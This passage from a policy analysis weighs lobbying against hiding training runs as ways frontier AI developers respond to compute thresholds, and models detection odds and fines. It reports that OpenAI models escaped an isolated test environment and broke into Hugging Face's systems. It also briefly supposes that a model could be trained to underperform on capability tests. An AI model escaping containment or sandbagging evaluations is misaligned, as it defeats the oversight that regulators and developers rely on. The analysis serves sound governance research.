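The second-quarter figures in the table come from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). Issue One is a nonprofit that wants to reduce the influence of money in politics. Tech Oversight published the group's first-quarter figures. All amounts are in millions of dollars and cover only federal lobbying.

| Company | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
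|---|---|---|
| Meta | 7.1 | Nearly 6 |
| Alphabet (Google's parent company) | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| Microsoft | 2.6 | About 3 |
| Anthropic | 1.6 | 1.97 |
| Nvidia | 1.3 | 1.25 |
| OpenAI | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Total | 17.7 | About 18.7 |

Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, again the most of any big technology company (Gold 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO). POGO seems to count more spending than Issue One does. Its reported 23% rise from the second quarter implies about $6.1 million for that quarter, but Issue One's figures for the same three companies total only $4.4 million. If Alphabet and Microsoft kept spending at their second-quarter rate, the six companies spent between $55 million and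 $60 million in nine months.

Most of this money went to issues other than compute thresholds. Issue One says Meta was seeking legal immunity in a bill on children's safety online. Anthropic's lobbyists worked on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Some of the spending has no specific target. Michael Beckel of Issue One told Fortune (2026) that companies "want to have friends in Washington who will listen to their perspectives".

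Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) found that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for work related to AI in 2025. That is an upper limit on spending to change compute thresholds, because it covers every client and every AI issue. More than 3,500 lobbyists, about a quarter of all those registered, worked on AI at least once that year, according to Public Citizen's *Generative Influence*, and many of them probably represented hospitals, banks or film studios. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress. If each got an equal share of the $130 million, a bill like the FRONTIER Act would get about $1.3 million.

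Frontier bills surely get more than an equal share of AI lobbying, because the richest companies care about them most. Perhaps 5% to 15% of AI lobbying spending, or roughly $6 million to $20 million a year across the industry, goes toward rules for frontier models, including preemption. The share should be higher at a company that only makes AI. Anthropic's lobbying spending in the second quarter was equivalent to about $8 million a year, so if 25% went toward frontier rules, that would be $2 million a year. Lobbying on the compute threshold itself probably gets very little money, since hardly anyone in the United States has asked for a higher one.

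Pisonero Hernández reported that large technology companies spent €73 million on EU lobbying in 2026, nearly 60% more than in 2020, and that Meta spent the most, at €10 million. These figures come from LobbyControl's *Report Lobby League 2026* (2026), which adds up what companies declare in the EU's lobbying register and leaves out any that declare less than €1 million a year. The campaign groups behind the report think companies spend more than they declare.

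AI was the tech industry's most lobbied topic in the first half of 2025, when the EU was drafting its code and guidelines, according to MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025). But the register doesn't show how much companies spent on lobbying about AI, let alone about the 10^25 threshold.

### Election spending and backlash

Companies and their executives have given far more to political groups than they spend on lobbying. AI developers, investors and executives gave over $180 million to political committees and nonprofits before the midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). The committees spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats, according to an independent tracker cited in Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Leading the Future, which started with about $100 million,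 had just over $20 million left.

The $180 million includes money from both sides. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, which wants stronger safeguards. A developer that wants weaker rules therefore has to outspend opponents who are also rich. In Alex Bores's New York primary, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry defeated its target but didn't gain an obvious ally.

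Public hostility has made this kind of spending less useful. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries but then mostly avoided close races. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the committees had noticed how unpopular AI was becoming. A simpler reason may also be that a donor who wants a grateful member of Congress takes less risk by backing a near-certain winner.

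In the largest expenditure on a close general election, committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline." Most of the Republicans that either network supported in the closest races also lost. Republicans did badly overall that night, so these losses don't prove that AI money hurt any candidate, but they make it harder for the networks to persuade politicians that their support is worth having.

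*Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brockman, OpenAI's president, told staff he had no plans to give Leading the Future a second $25 million and called the matter "so much of a distraction". In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. Defending a donation also takes up senior executives' time, which disclosure forms don't record.

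Lobbying can also damage a company's credibility. Earle reports that some lawmakers suspect Anthropic of using safety to shut out competitors. Lawmakers depend on developers for technical advice, such as estimates of how much compute the next generation of models will need, and a developer they distrust will have less influence on every later bill.

In the earlier test, backlash raises L, the cost of lobbying, and lowers p, the amount lobbying adds to the chance of changing the rule. If a campaign annoys legislators so much that they prefer a stricter rule, p is negative and the company would have done better not to lobby.

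### The cost of getting caught

The state fines are small. The table shows the most a hypothetical company with $50 billion in yearly revenue would pay for a single violation, such as failing to publish a report on one hidden model.

| Law | Maximum fine | For this company |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | $1 million |
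| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1.5 billion |
| FRONTIER Act (not yet law) | $1 million per violation per day | $365 million after a year |

Legislators cut California's fine from $10 million to $1 million while narrowing the bill, according to the September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The cut makes little difference to a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, which takes in $10 million in less than two hours.

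Lying would usually break a second rule. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about a model's catastrophic risks, and it forbids large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. A large developer that published a framework for "all our frontier models" and hid one of them would be misleading people about its compliance. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith wouldn't protect it, since it would know the truth. A false compute figure on its own doesn't clearly fit either ban, because it isn't directly about risk.

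Other laws on false statements could apply too. Knowingly lying to a federal agency about something material is a crime in the United States, so false reports under the FRONTIER Act could send executives to prison as well as cost the company money. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine a company up to the same 3% limit for giving it misleading information. Investors can sue a listed company that misled them about something important.

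The Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Losing the European market for even a few months could cost a frontier developer more than the fine. Business customers elsewhere might also leave, because they'd have reason to doubt the company's other claims about its models.

The largest possible loss is in the company's value. The Campaign Legal Center put OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each in September 2026. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading in November, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). If a scandal took 2% off a trillion-dollar company, shareholders would lose $20 billion, which is 20,000 times California's maximum fine for one violation.

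Splitting a training run across several sites to hide it generally makes it slower or more expensive, even if nobody discovers it, because the machines have to exchange results over longer and slower connections.

Staff may also report the company. SB 53 protects employees who tell the attorney general that their employer has violated the law, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. This protection covers only employees whose jobs involve the risk of critical safety incidents, which may leave out an engineer who only knows how long a run lasted. But an older California law forbids employers to punish any employee who reports what they reasonably believe is a violation.

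### Three rules compared

We can now apply the earlier test with more realistic numbers. Lobbying is cheaper than covert evasion when ne + qS > L + (1 − p)BT, where the left side is the cost of hiding runs and the right side is the cost of lobbying plus the expected cost of complying if lobbying fails.

Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion plans ten large training runs over the next five years. Hiding each one (e) would cost $20 million. The chance that a regulator discovers at least one of them (q) is 25%, or just under 3% for each run. Exposure (S) would cost the company $20 billion, which is 2% of its value. These figures are assumptions, and q is probably the least certain, because nobody knows how many companies have hidden a run successfully.

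The developer faces one of three rules:

- A transparency duty costs $3 million a year in staff time and paperwork. The developer can spend $3 million on lobbying to raise the chance of repeal by 10 percentage points.
- A testing duty delays each release by three months. There are two releases a year, and each month of delay costs $100 million in lost profit, so the duty costs $600 million a year. Lobbying costs $50 million and adds 5 points.
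- A cap on training prevents the developer from building its next generation of models, which costs it $10 billion a year. Lobbying costs $200 million, slightly more than the AI industry's political donations before the midterms, and adds 5 points.

The table gives the average cost of each response over five years, in millions of dollars. This is based on the assumption, generous to evasion, that hiding the runs saves the whole cost of complying with the rule.

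| Response | Transparency duty | Release delays | Training cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 15 | 3,000 | 50,000 |
| Lobby, and comply if that fails | 16.5 | 2,900 | 47,700 |
| Hide the runs | 5,200 | 5,200 | 5,200 |

Compliance is the cheapest response to a transparency duty. Even $3 million a year may be too high an estimate for California's basic report on each new model, which covers details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. Developers can put this information in the model cards that many of them already publish. Large developers also have to write a safety framework and summarize their risk assessments, but they can redact trade secrets.

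Hiding the runs makes no sense here, whatever the chance of discovery (q), because concealment alone would cost $200 million, more than 13 times as much as compliance. Even if concealment were free, hiding would be cheaper than compliance only if q were below 0.1%.

The state fines contribute almost nothing to this result. Ten hidden models could bring fines of $10 million in California and $28 million in New York, if New York treated every model after the first as a repeat violation. With a 25% chance of discovery, the expected total is $9.5 million, less than the $15 million cost of compliance. A developer that could hide its runs for free and cared only about these fines would hide them. The main deterrent for a large developer is the possible damage to the rest of its business.

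**Release delays.** Lobbying comes out ahead by only $100 million out of $3 billion, because it usually fails and the developer then still faces the delays. It is worth the money if it raises the chance of repeal by at least 1.7 percentage points. A smaller campaign could also pay off. In Kang's study of energy policy, spending $3 million raised a coalition's chance of success by about 1.2 percentage points. The same increase here would be worth $36 million (1.2% of $3 billion).

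Whether lobbying is cheaper than hiding depends on two uncertain numbers, the chance of discovery and the cost of a month's delay. Hiding becomes cheaper if the chance of discovery is below 13.5% or if each month of delay costs more than about $180 million. That delay cost is plausible for a company with $50 billion in revenue, since a new model could easily bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a month.

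The cost of a delay depends on whether competitors are delayed too. If every developer has to wait three months, customers have no better alternative, and developers recover some of the lost sales later. But even a rule that costs honest developers fairly little can be tempting to break, because a developer that secretly evaded it would gain a lead over the others.

Under a training cap, hiding training runs is by far the cheapest single response. Lobbying alone barely reduces the expected loss, because it improves the developer's chance of escaping a $50 billion loss (BT) by only 5 percentage points. The developer could save another $60 million on average by lobbying first and hiding its runs only if the campaign failed.

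A government that capped training would presumably enforce the cap more seriously than California enforces its reporting rules, so a 25% chance of discovery and a $20 billion loss may both be too low. The table below shows, for different costs of exposure, the chance of discovery below which hiding is cheaper than lobbying.

| Cost of exposure | Release delays | Training cap |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion (1% of the company's value) | 27% | Hiding is always cheaper |
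| $20 billion (2%) | 13.5% | Hiding is always cheaper |
| $50 billion (5%) | 5.4% | 95% |
| $100 billion (10%) | 2.7% | 47.5% |

Fines alone would do little to deter a company from evading a cap on training compute. Under the EU's 3% limit, the hypothetical company would pay at most $1.5 billion for a violation, while the cap costs it $10 billion a year. To deter evasion, exposure would have to threaten a large part of the company's value, and the chance of discovery would have to be close to one half. None of the laws described so far caps training, so no developer currently faces this choice.

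The calculation assumes the developer cares only about average costs. Many executives wouldn't lie to a regulator even if it were profitable, and fear of prison or of losing their careers might deter others. But an executive who thinks a competitor is already cheating may be less reluctant. The calculation estimates how strong the temptation is, and some companies will resist it better than others.

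### Why developers fight cheap rules

If a light transparency duty costs so little to comply with, the test suggests that lobbying against it isn't worth the money. A $3 million campaign against a duty that costs $15 million would need to raise the chance of repeal by 20 percentage points to break even. Yet trade groups that represent some of the largest developers fought SB 53.

One reason is that an additional request is cheap. Alphabet had 111 federal lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026, and a company with that many can oppose one more bill for much less than $3 million. If adding a few paragraphs to a letter and attending some meetings costs $100,000, the effort breaks even if it raises the chance of success by 0.7 percentage points. Trade groups lower the cost to each company further by splitting it among their members.

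Fear of later rules probably matters more. If the developer thinks there's a 10% chance that the transparency duty will turn into the testing duty above, which would cost it $3 billion, the light duty has an expected cost of $315 million instead of $15 million. A 10-point better chance of removing it is then worth about $31 million, roughly ten times the $3 million spent to get it. Such a developer would care more about who has the power to expand the duty than about the report it has to file today, which fits the Chamber of Commerce coalition's success in ending the attorney general's power to change SB 53's definitions.

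The same fear can lead a developer to support a light duty. If accepting the transparency duty lowers the chance of the testing duty from 10% to 5%, it saves the developer $150 million on average, ten times what the transparency duty costs. It may also earn the company goodwill with legislators. Anthropic and OpenAI may have endorsed the Illinois law partly for this reason. A developer's position on a cheap rule may depend mostly on whether it expects the rule to lead to stricter ones or to satisfy the people asking for them.

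## Where does lobbying fail to take the place of evasion?

The comparison so far depends on lawmakers being willing to listen to the developer. If they aren't, p (the amount by which lobbying raises the chance of a change) is close to zero, and even a cheap campaign wastes money. The developer then has to comply, arrange its affairs so that the rule doesn't apply, or hide what it is doing.

### Developers with little voice

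Small firms have had powerful people speaking for them, but they don't choose what those allies ask for. Investors helped them win two cost tests in SB 1047. In October 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked a draft federal bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill treated models above 10^25 operations as frontier models, and Sacks said it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he repeated the warning on 30 November. Start-ups get this help free, but one that wanted a different rule for counting synthetic data might find nobody to request it.

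Volunteers who pool their computers over the internet have almost no influence on lawmakers, but they also have far too little computing power to reach today's thresholds. If a home graphics card sustained 3 × 10^13 operations a second, it would perform about 10^21 in a year, so a run of 10^26 would need 100,000 cards for a year. A project that size could hardly stay secret, but it might still escape punishment because a loose group of volunteers has no revenue and perhaps no legal owner to fine.

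A foreign developer, such as a Chinese company, can't expect to win over many legislators in Albany or Washington, but it may not need to hide anything either. Its chips, staff and records are out of the regulator's reach, and if it has few assets or customers in the state, it can ignore the reporting duties. To close this gap, Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed barring countries without a certified system of frontier regulation from importing the most advanced chips. Even a company with no customers abroad would then have something to lose. Belfield conceded that the case for his scheme would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly or developers got better at spreading training across many sites.

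A treaty would take influence away from large developers too. Suppose five governments agree to cap training compute, and all five must consent to any change. Even if a developer had an independent 20% chance of persuading each one, it would have about a 0.03% chance of persuading them all. If the cap costs it $50 billion, that chance is worth about $16 million. Real governments influence one another, so the odds could be better, and a developer might also persuade its own government to withdraw. In the earlier cost comparison, hiding was the cheapest single response to the training cap even though lobbying had a much better chance of success than it would under this treaty.

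A government that regrets signing might also help its companies cheat, which is one reason Belfield wanted an international agency to monitor national regulators. Inspectors would need accurate records of how companies use their chips. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposed that each company log all its computing work in a database. They argued that these logs alone couldn't verify a slowdown, because companies would face heavy pressure to cheat, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

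That would be accurate enough to show roughly how a company divides its computing between research and customers, which Dean and Larsen wanted to measure, but perhaps not to find a single training run. If a company's chips perform 10^28 operations a year and the error is a share of that total, a 6% error is 6 × 10^26 operations, equal to six training runs at California's threshold.

### After a campaign fails

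OpenAI opposed SB 1047, and in 2025 it failed to persuade California to accept other frameworks in place of the state's own rules. It didn't support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it. But on 21 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, it asked California to make SB 53 stricter by having developers monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, before release.

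The request followed an embarrassing incident in July, when OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated environment during an internal test of hacking ability and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Critics quoted by The Next Web suspected OpenAI wanted credit for caution while advertising how powerful its unreleased models were. That may be partly true, but the company was still asking for more regulation from a state where its lobbying had failed.

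No large developer is known to have left California over SB 53. Meta dissented openly by refusing to sign the EU's code of practice, and the AI Act still binds the company.

The closest thing to a known breach is a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that it was the first model OpenAI rated a "high" cybersecurity risk under its own safety framework. The framework requires extra safeguards for such models, for example to stop them from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI released the model without those safeguards. That could violate SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

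OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It argued that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy (the ability to work alone for long periods). Its tests and internal safety advisers had found no such autonomy. But OpenAI also admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for autonomy. Nathan Calvin, by then at the advocacy group Encode, thought the wording was clear and that OpenAI hadn't followed it. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

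In February the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. No official finding was public by early December, so the breach remains an allegation.

Even if the allegation is true, this wasn't covert exit. OpenAI didn't deny that the law covered it, and in the safety report that came with the model, it published the first interpretation of the promise it had written. It was more like a taxpayer who openly claims a doubtful deduction than one who hides income. SB 53 makes such disputes likely because, as the California State Assembly committee explained, it sets no particular standard for what developers disclose.

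The Hugging Face incident was more serious but apparently broke no threshold law. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that developers must report only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. In August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states still wrote to OpenAI that it had failed to ensure its test environment was secure. Iowa isn't one of the three states with a frontier law, so a developer that considers only the fines in those laws will underestimate S, its loss if something goes wrong in public.

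### When lobbying makes evasion cheaper

Lobbying and evasion can also work together. The testing duty discussed earlier costs a developer $3 billion over five years in delayed releases. With a 25% chance of discovery, hiding its runs costs more than complying, at $5.2 billion on average. If the developer first persuades the legislature to drop outside audits, and the chance of discovery falls to 10%, hiding the runs costs an average of $2.2 billion, which is $800 million less than complying, even though the threshold and the duty haven't changed. The developer needn't have planned this. It might oppose audits because they are expensive and notice years later that it could save money by hiding its runs.

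California dropped audits from SB 53 to answer opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). The law firm ZwillGen notes that SB 53 also lacks SB 1047's penalties based on computing costs. In 2026, Newsom signed two laws that set up a voluntary scheme for verifying AI safety and a register of AI auditors, but *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that no California law requires developers to be audited.

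Developers also influence how others measure their work, because they know the most about it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a way to report how a company allocates its compute. Anthropic also let METR, a nonprofit evaluator, study how much AI was speeding up its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing, but outsiders can't check those conclusions against the redacted evidence.

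Experts also move between the two sides. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) advises on how to carry out SB 53, including which companies it should cover. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer has joined the state office that receives incident reports. The report discloses these moves, which are unsurprising in a field with few experts. But a developer that hires such people gains a good idea of how the state is likely to read its own rules.

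There is little sign so far that any developer has lobbied for weaker checks to cheat. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the Illinois law, which requires yearly audits. A company planning to hide training runs would presumably have fought it. California may also restore the checks it gave up. In November 2026 a state report recommended mandatory independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

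### What the lack of known cases can show

No developer is publicly known to have hidden or misreported a training run to escape a compute threshold. But lobbying is easier to observe than evasion because it leaves documents. Companies file spending reports, and the German parliament publishes their position papers. California's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to SB 53's definitions by 1 January 2027 and may publish the comments it received with the senders' names, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. Successful concealment leaves no such record, so lobbying would look like the usual response even if evasion were common.

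The lack of publicly known hidden runs is stronger evidence against their existence if such runs would be easy to discover. If each hidden run has a chance d of becoming public, the chance that all k of them stay hidden is (1 − d)^k. The table shows this chance for several invented cases.

| Hidden runs | 3% chance of exposure each | 10% each | 30% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 90% | 70% |
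| 5 | 86% | 59% | 17% |
| 20 | 54% | 12% | Under 0.1% |

If exposure is likely, the lack of known cases is strong evidence against widespread cheating. But if each hidden run has only a 3% chance of being exposed, there could be 20 of them and we'd still have a slightly better than even chance of hearing about none.

The true chance of being caught may well be low. Outsiders often estimate a model's training compute from clues such as its price and speed, and they can be badly wrong. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December that people had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The forum commenter Vladimir Nesov had guessed that one group of Claude models took 3 × 10^26 operations in pre-training. After the company's disclosure, he considered a figure about a quarter of that, in a reply to backslashN.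 If careful outsiders can be that wrong about a company that wasn't lying, they probably wouldn't notice if a company understated its total by 20%.

The Hugging Face incident also shows that a lack of reports is weak evidence that nothing has happened. When KQED covered it in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that their models had escaped containment, and KQED warned that other developers might have had similar cases. Meta disclosed one within days. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself, before OpenAI connected it to an OpenAI test, but a hidden training run doesn't break into anyone's systems, so no victim is likely to report it.

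Watchdog groups could fill some of the gap, as the Midas Project tried to do with GPT-5.3-Codex, but they work from public documents and are vulnerable to pressure. OpenAI had earlier subpoenaed the group for its communications with journalists, lawmakers and former OpenAI employees, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, suspected that OpenAI wanted to overwhelm it with paperwork while regulators considered the company's restructuring. He wrote that if OpenAI had asked him whether Elon Musk was funding him, he would have answered.

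The lack of evasion cases also has innocent explanations. California's law is 11 months old, few models are known to exceed 10^26 operations, and the duties cost far less than concealment would. Developers have therefore had little reason to cheat, and their compliance with a cheap rule is poor evidence of what they would do under one that cost them billions.

### Models that fall below the line

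A threshold can also fail to cover frontier models when nobody lobbies or cheats. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says that some of the 2026 Claude models that stayed below 10^26 operations advanced the frontier. His figure includes reinforcement learning, which the American state laws count, so these models aren't below the threshold merely because the company left that work out.

SB 53 covers any developer with at least one model above 10^26 operations, but only new or substantially modified models above that line need reports, according to National Law Review. The table applies these rules to three invented companies, each with more than $500 million in revenue.

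| Models | Must publish a safety framework | Model reports required |
|---|---|---|
| One at 3 × 10^26 and five at 6 × 10^25 | Yes | One |
| Six at 6 × 10^25, all highly capable | No | None |
| One at 1.2 × 10^26, weaker than all the others | Yes | One |

The second company has no duties under the law, while the third has all of them because it trains less efficiently. Anthropic is probably like the first company. Nesov thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, took more than 10^26 operations and several of its Opus models took less, but it hasn't published figures for each model.

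Better methods will push more models below the threshold. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 3 × 10^26 operations today could be matched with 10^26 in a year. Sacks put leading models at about 10^27, and at the same rate their equivalents would reach the threshold in just over two years. In *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), Orrick expected the law to cover more models over time as computing improved. Both can happen at once, because developers will keep using more compute for their largest models while models that need less compute catch up with last year's best.

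Epoch AI and Google DeepMind staff argued in 2025 that training compute was becoming a less reliable guide to a model's ability. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute. Since then, developers have relied more on reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning and fine-tuning and can add much more ability per operation than pre-training. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on a set of hard science questions, against 48% for GPT-4o, the model it was probably built on. Epoch AI guessed that the extra training took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute.

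A simple total doesn't distinguish pre-training from reasoning training. A model with 5 × 10^25 operations of pre-training and 4 × 10^25 of reasoning training stays below California's threshold, while one with 1.1 × 10^26 of pre-training alone exceeds it and could easily be the less capable of the two.

Epoch AI also pointed to work that the usual totals leave out, such as training the large model that a distilled model learns from. DistilBERT, an early distilled model from 2019, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the training compute. Tools such as web search and coding environments can also make a finished model more capable without further training.

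Kaplan's disclosure supports the general argument, but it doesn't show which methods saved Anthropic the most compute, and the remedy depends on the method. Epoch AI thought lawmakers could account for better pre-training by updating the threshold from time to time, but that lowering it wouldn't fix a count that treats every operation alike. Like Heim and Koessler, Epoch AI still saw value in compute as a first filter.

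Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a lower threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers. McCandlish said the change might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because it believes it trains more efficiently. It is unusual for a company to ask for a rule that covers more of its own models, though this rule would also bind its rivals. Sacks's objection on behalf of start-ups has some force if the threshold applies to everyone, since 10^25 operations would cost only $10 million at the price used earlier. The objection is much weaker if a revenue test exempts small companies.

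McCandlish also said that relying only on the 10^26 compute threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. KQED's explanation, that the law defines incidents narrowly and excludes evaluations, is more convincing because both limits would have applied at any threshold.

As training comes to need less compute, a developer whose model falls below SB 53's threshold has no need to hide it. Under a treaty that lowers its cap to keep up, however, a developer could still want to hide a run, and would need fewer chips for it. The run would then be less expensive to conceal and inspectors would be less likely to notice it. backslashN worried that small, unmonitored clusters might soon be able to train dangerous models, or already could. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. He estimated that matching the first version of Fable would still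 take about 10^26 operations, even with the newest methods.

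## What should rule-makers do if lobbying is the likelier response?

Lawmakers who expect developers to lobby face a trade-off when they set a compute threshold. If an agency can change the threshold, it can keep up with the technology, but companies can press the agency for a more favorable one at every review. A threshold fixed in statute is harder for companies to change, but it also goes out of date.

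An outdated compute threshold can benefit a developer that trains efficiently, which only has to persuade officials not to change it. Giving officials the power to update it doesn't solve this by itself, since the European Commission has that power and hasn't used it.

### Revision by an agency

SB 53 lets California's Department of Technology recommend a new definition but leaves the decision to the legislature. Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, urged the state's expert panel to make updating central to any AI law. They saw three obstacles: companies can't plan if the law's scope keeps changing, legislators fear that an agency will stretch the law beyond its purpose, and a state agency may not know enough to pick a good threshold.

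Their remedies include reviews at predictable intervals, public notice, and a named agency with enough data and expert advice. They also recommend a purpose clause, which states in the law what updates are for. One of their examples would let updates cover only models that are the most advanced in some domain or that substantially increase a particular risk.

That clause would protect companies from an overreaching agency by limiting which models an update can add. But it wouldn't limit which models an update can drop, so it wouldn't protect the public if the agency gave in to companies. A better clause would also require the agency to keep the most advanced models covered, so that anyone could challenge a threshold increase that exempted them. The FRONTIER Act needs something like this, because it lets an official raise the thresholds but not lower them.

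*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests using capability tests to calibrate the compute threshold over time. If models just below the threshold now pass tests that only models above it passed a year ago, the threshold is probably too high. The tests give officials some evidence of their own, but officials still have to use judgment, and each review gives companies another chance to lobby. Start-ups, unlike large developers, probably can't afford to take part every time.

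### A formula that follows the frontier

If the law sets the threshold by formula, rule-makers don't have to decide regularly what it should be. For example, the law could cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Belfield also wanted the threshold to rise over time so that it would affect only a few frontier systems.

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models each kind of threshold would cover. They projected the total compute available for AI, estimated the share that developers would use for training, and divided that share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. They expected 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. In their median forecast, the one-tenth formula would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models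 a year, which suits an authority with a fixed number of staff.

The main objection is that the formula tracks how much compute developers use rather than how dangerous their models are. If the largest run grows fourfold a year, a model at today's frontier falls below the threshold after about 20 months, although it is no safer. A single very large run can also exempt everyone else. If one company trained a model with 10^28 operations, the threshold would jump to 10^27. Developers that get good results from less compute would benefit most.

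Officials would also need to know the size of the largest run, which developers seldom publish. Companies could still lobby to raise the threshold from a tenth of the largest run to a third. That would help them more than a one-off increase in a fixed threshold, because the benefit wouldn't shrink as training runs grow.

### Rules for companies

A law could instead cover everything that a large AI developer trains. The developer would then gain nothing by keeping any one model below a compute threshold, and nobody would have to argue about whether synthetic data counts toward it. Spending and revenue, which could define a large developer, are also harder to hide than compute.

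In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) advised against thresholds based on ordinary measures of company size, because small companies can have powerful models and even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI might look small by head count. Weil and colleagues also preferred compute thresholds to company-level ones.

A test of spending on AI avoids some of these problems. It would cover a laboratory that has raised billions but sells nothing. The revenue test that Anthropic proposed and California adopted mostly exempts such a laboratory. The FRONTIER Act has a spending test, but it applies only to developers that also have enough revenue and a model above 10^26 operations. A spending test alone would still miss a cheap, dangerous model from a small company. Companies would also lobby over what counts as AI spending, for example whether it includes chips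 that a cloud provider buys for its customers.

### Tests of capability and use

Capability tests come closest to measuring what lawmakers worry about. Bommasani and colleagues called both these tests and measures of a model's impact promising, but thought neither was ready to replace compute. Experts don't agree on which risk tests to trust, and developers of open models may not know how many people use them. Test results also come later than a compute estimate, and user counts come later still, after release.

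The European Commission's Joint Research Centre published a study led by Paul Röttger and Dirk Hovy on "reach", the number of people who use a model directly. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes a system in which developers would report their user numbers every month, and models that reached millions of people could face extra oversight. Most companies already track these figures. The researchers propose measuring reach because a biased or misleading model can do widespread harm without being especially capable. They acknowledge that their proposal would bring more companies under the law and require regulators to learn how to monitor harms such as misinformation.

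A reach test would not cover a powerful model that a company uses only internally, and a capability test would not cover a popular but mediocre one. A developer might also train its model to do badly on capability tests. Either test strengthens the law if it applies in addition to the compute threshold, but weakens it if developers can choose it instead, as Microsoft wanted.

The table applies five tests to four invented models. The largest run so far took 3 × 10^27 operations, and each of the large companies spends more than $1 billion a year on AI.

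| Model | Above 10^26 | At least a tenth of the largest run | Developer spends over $1 billion a year | Shows dangerous abilities | Over 45 million monthly users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient new model from a large company (6 × 10^25, 20 million users) | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Capable distilled model from a start-up (3 × 10^24, 1 million users) | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Old, popular chatbot from a large company (1.5 × 10^26, 60 million users) | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
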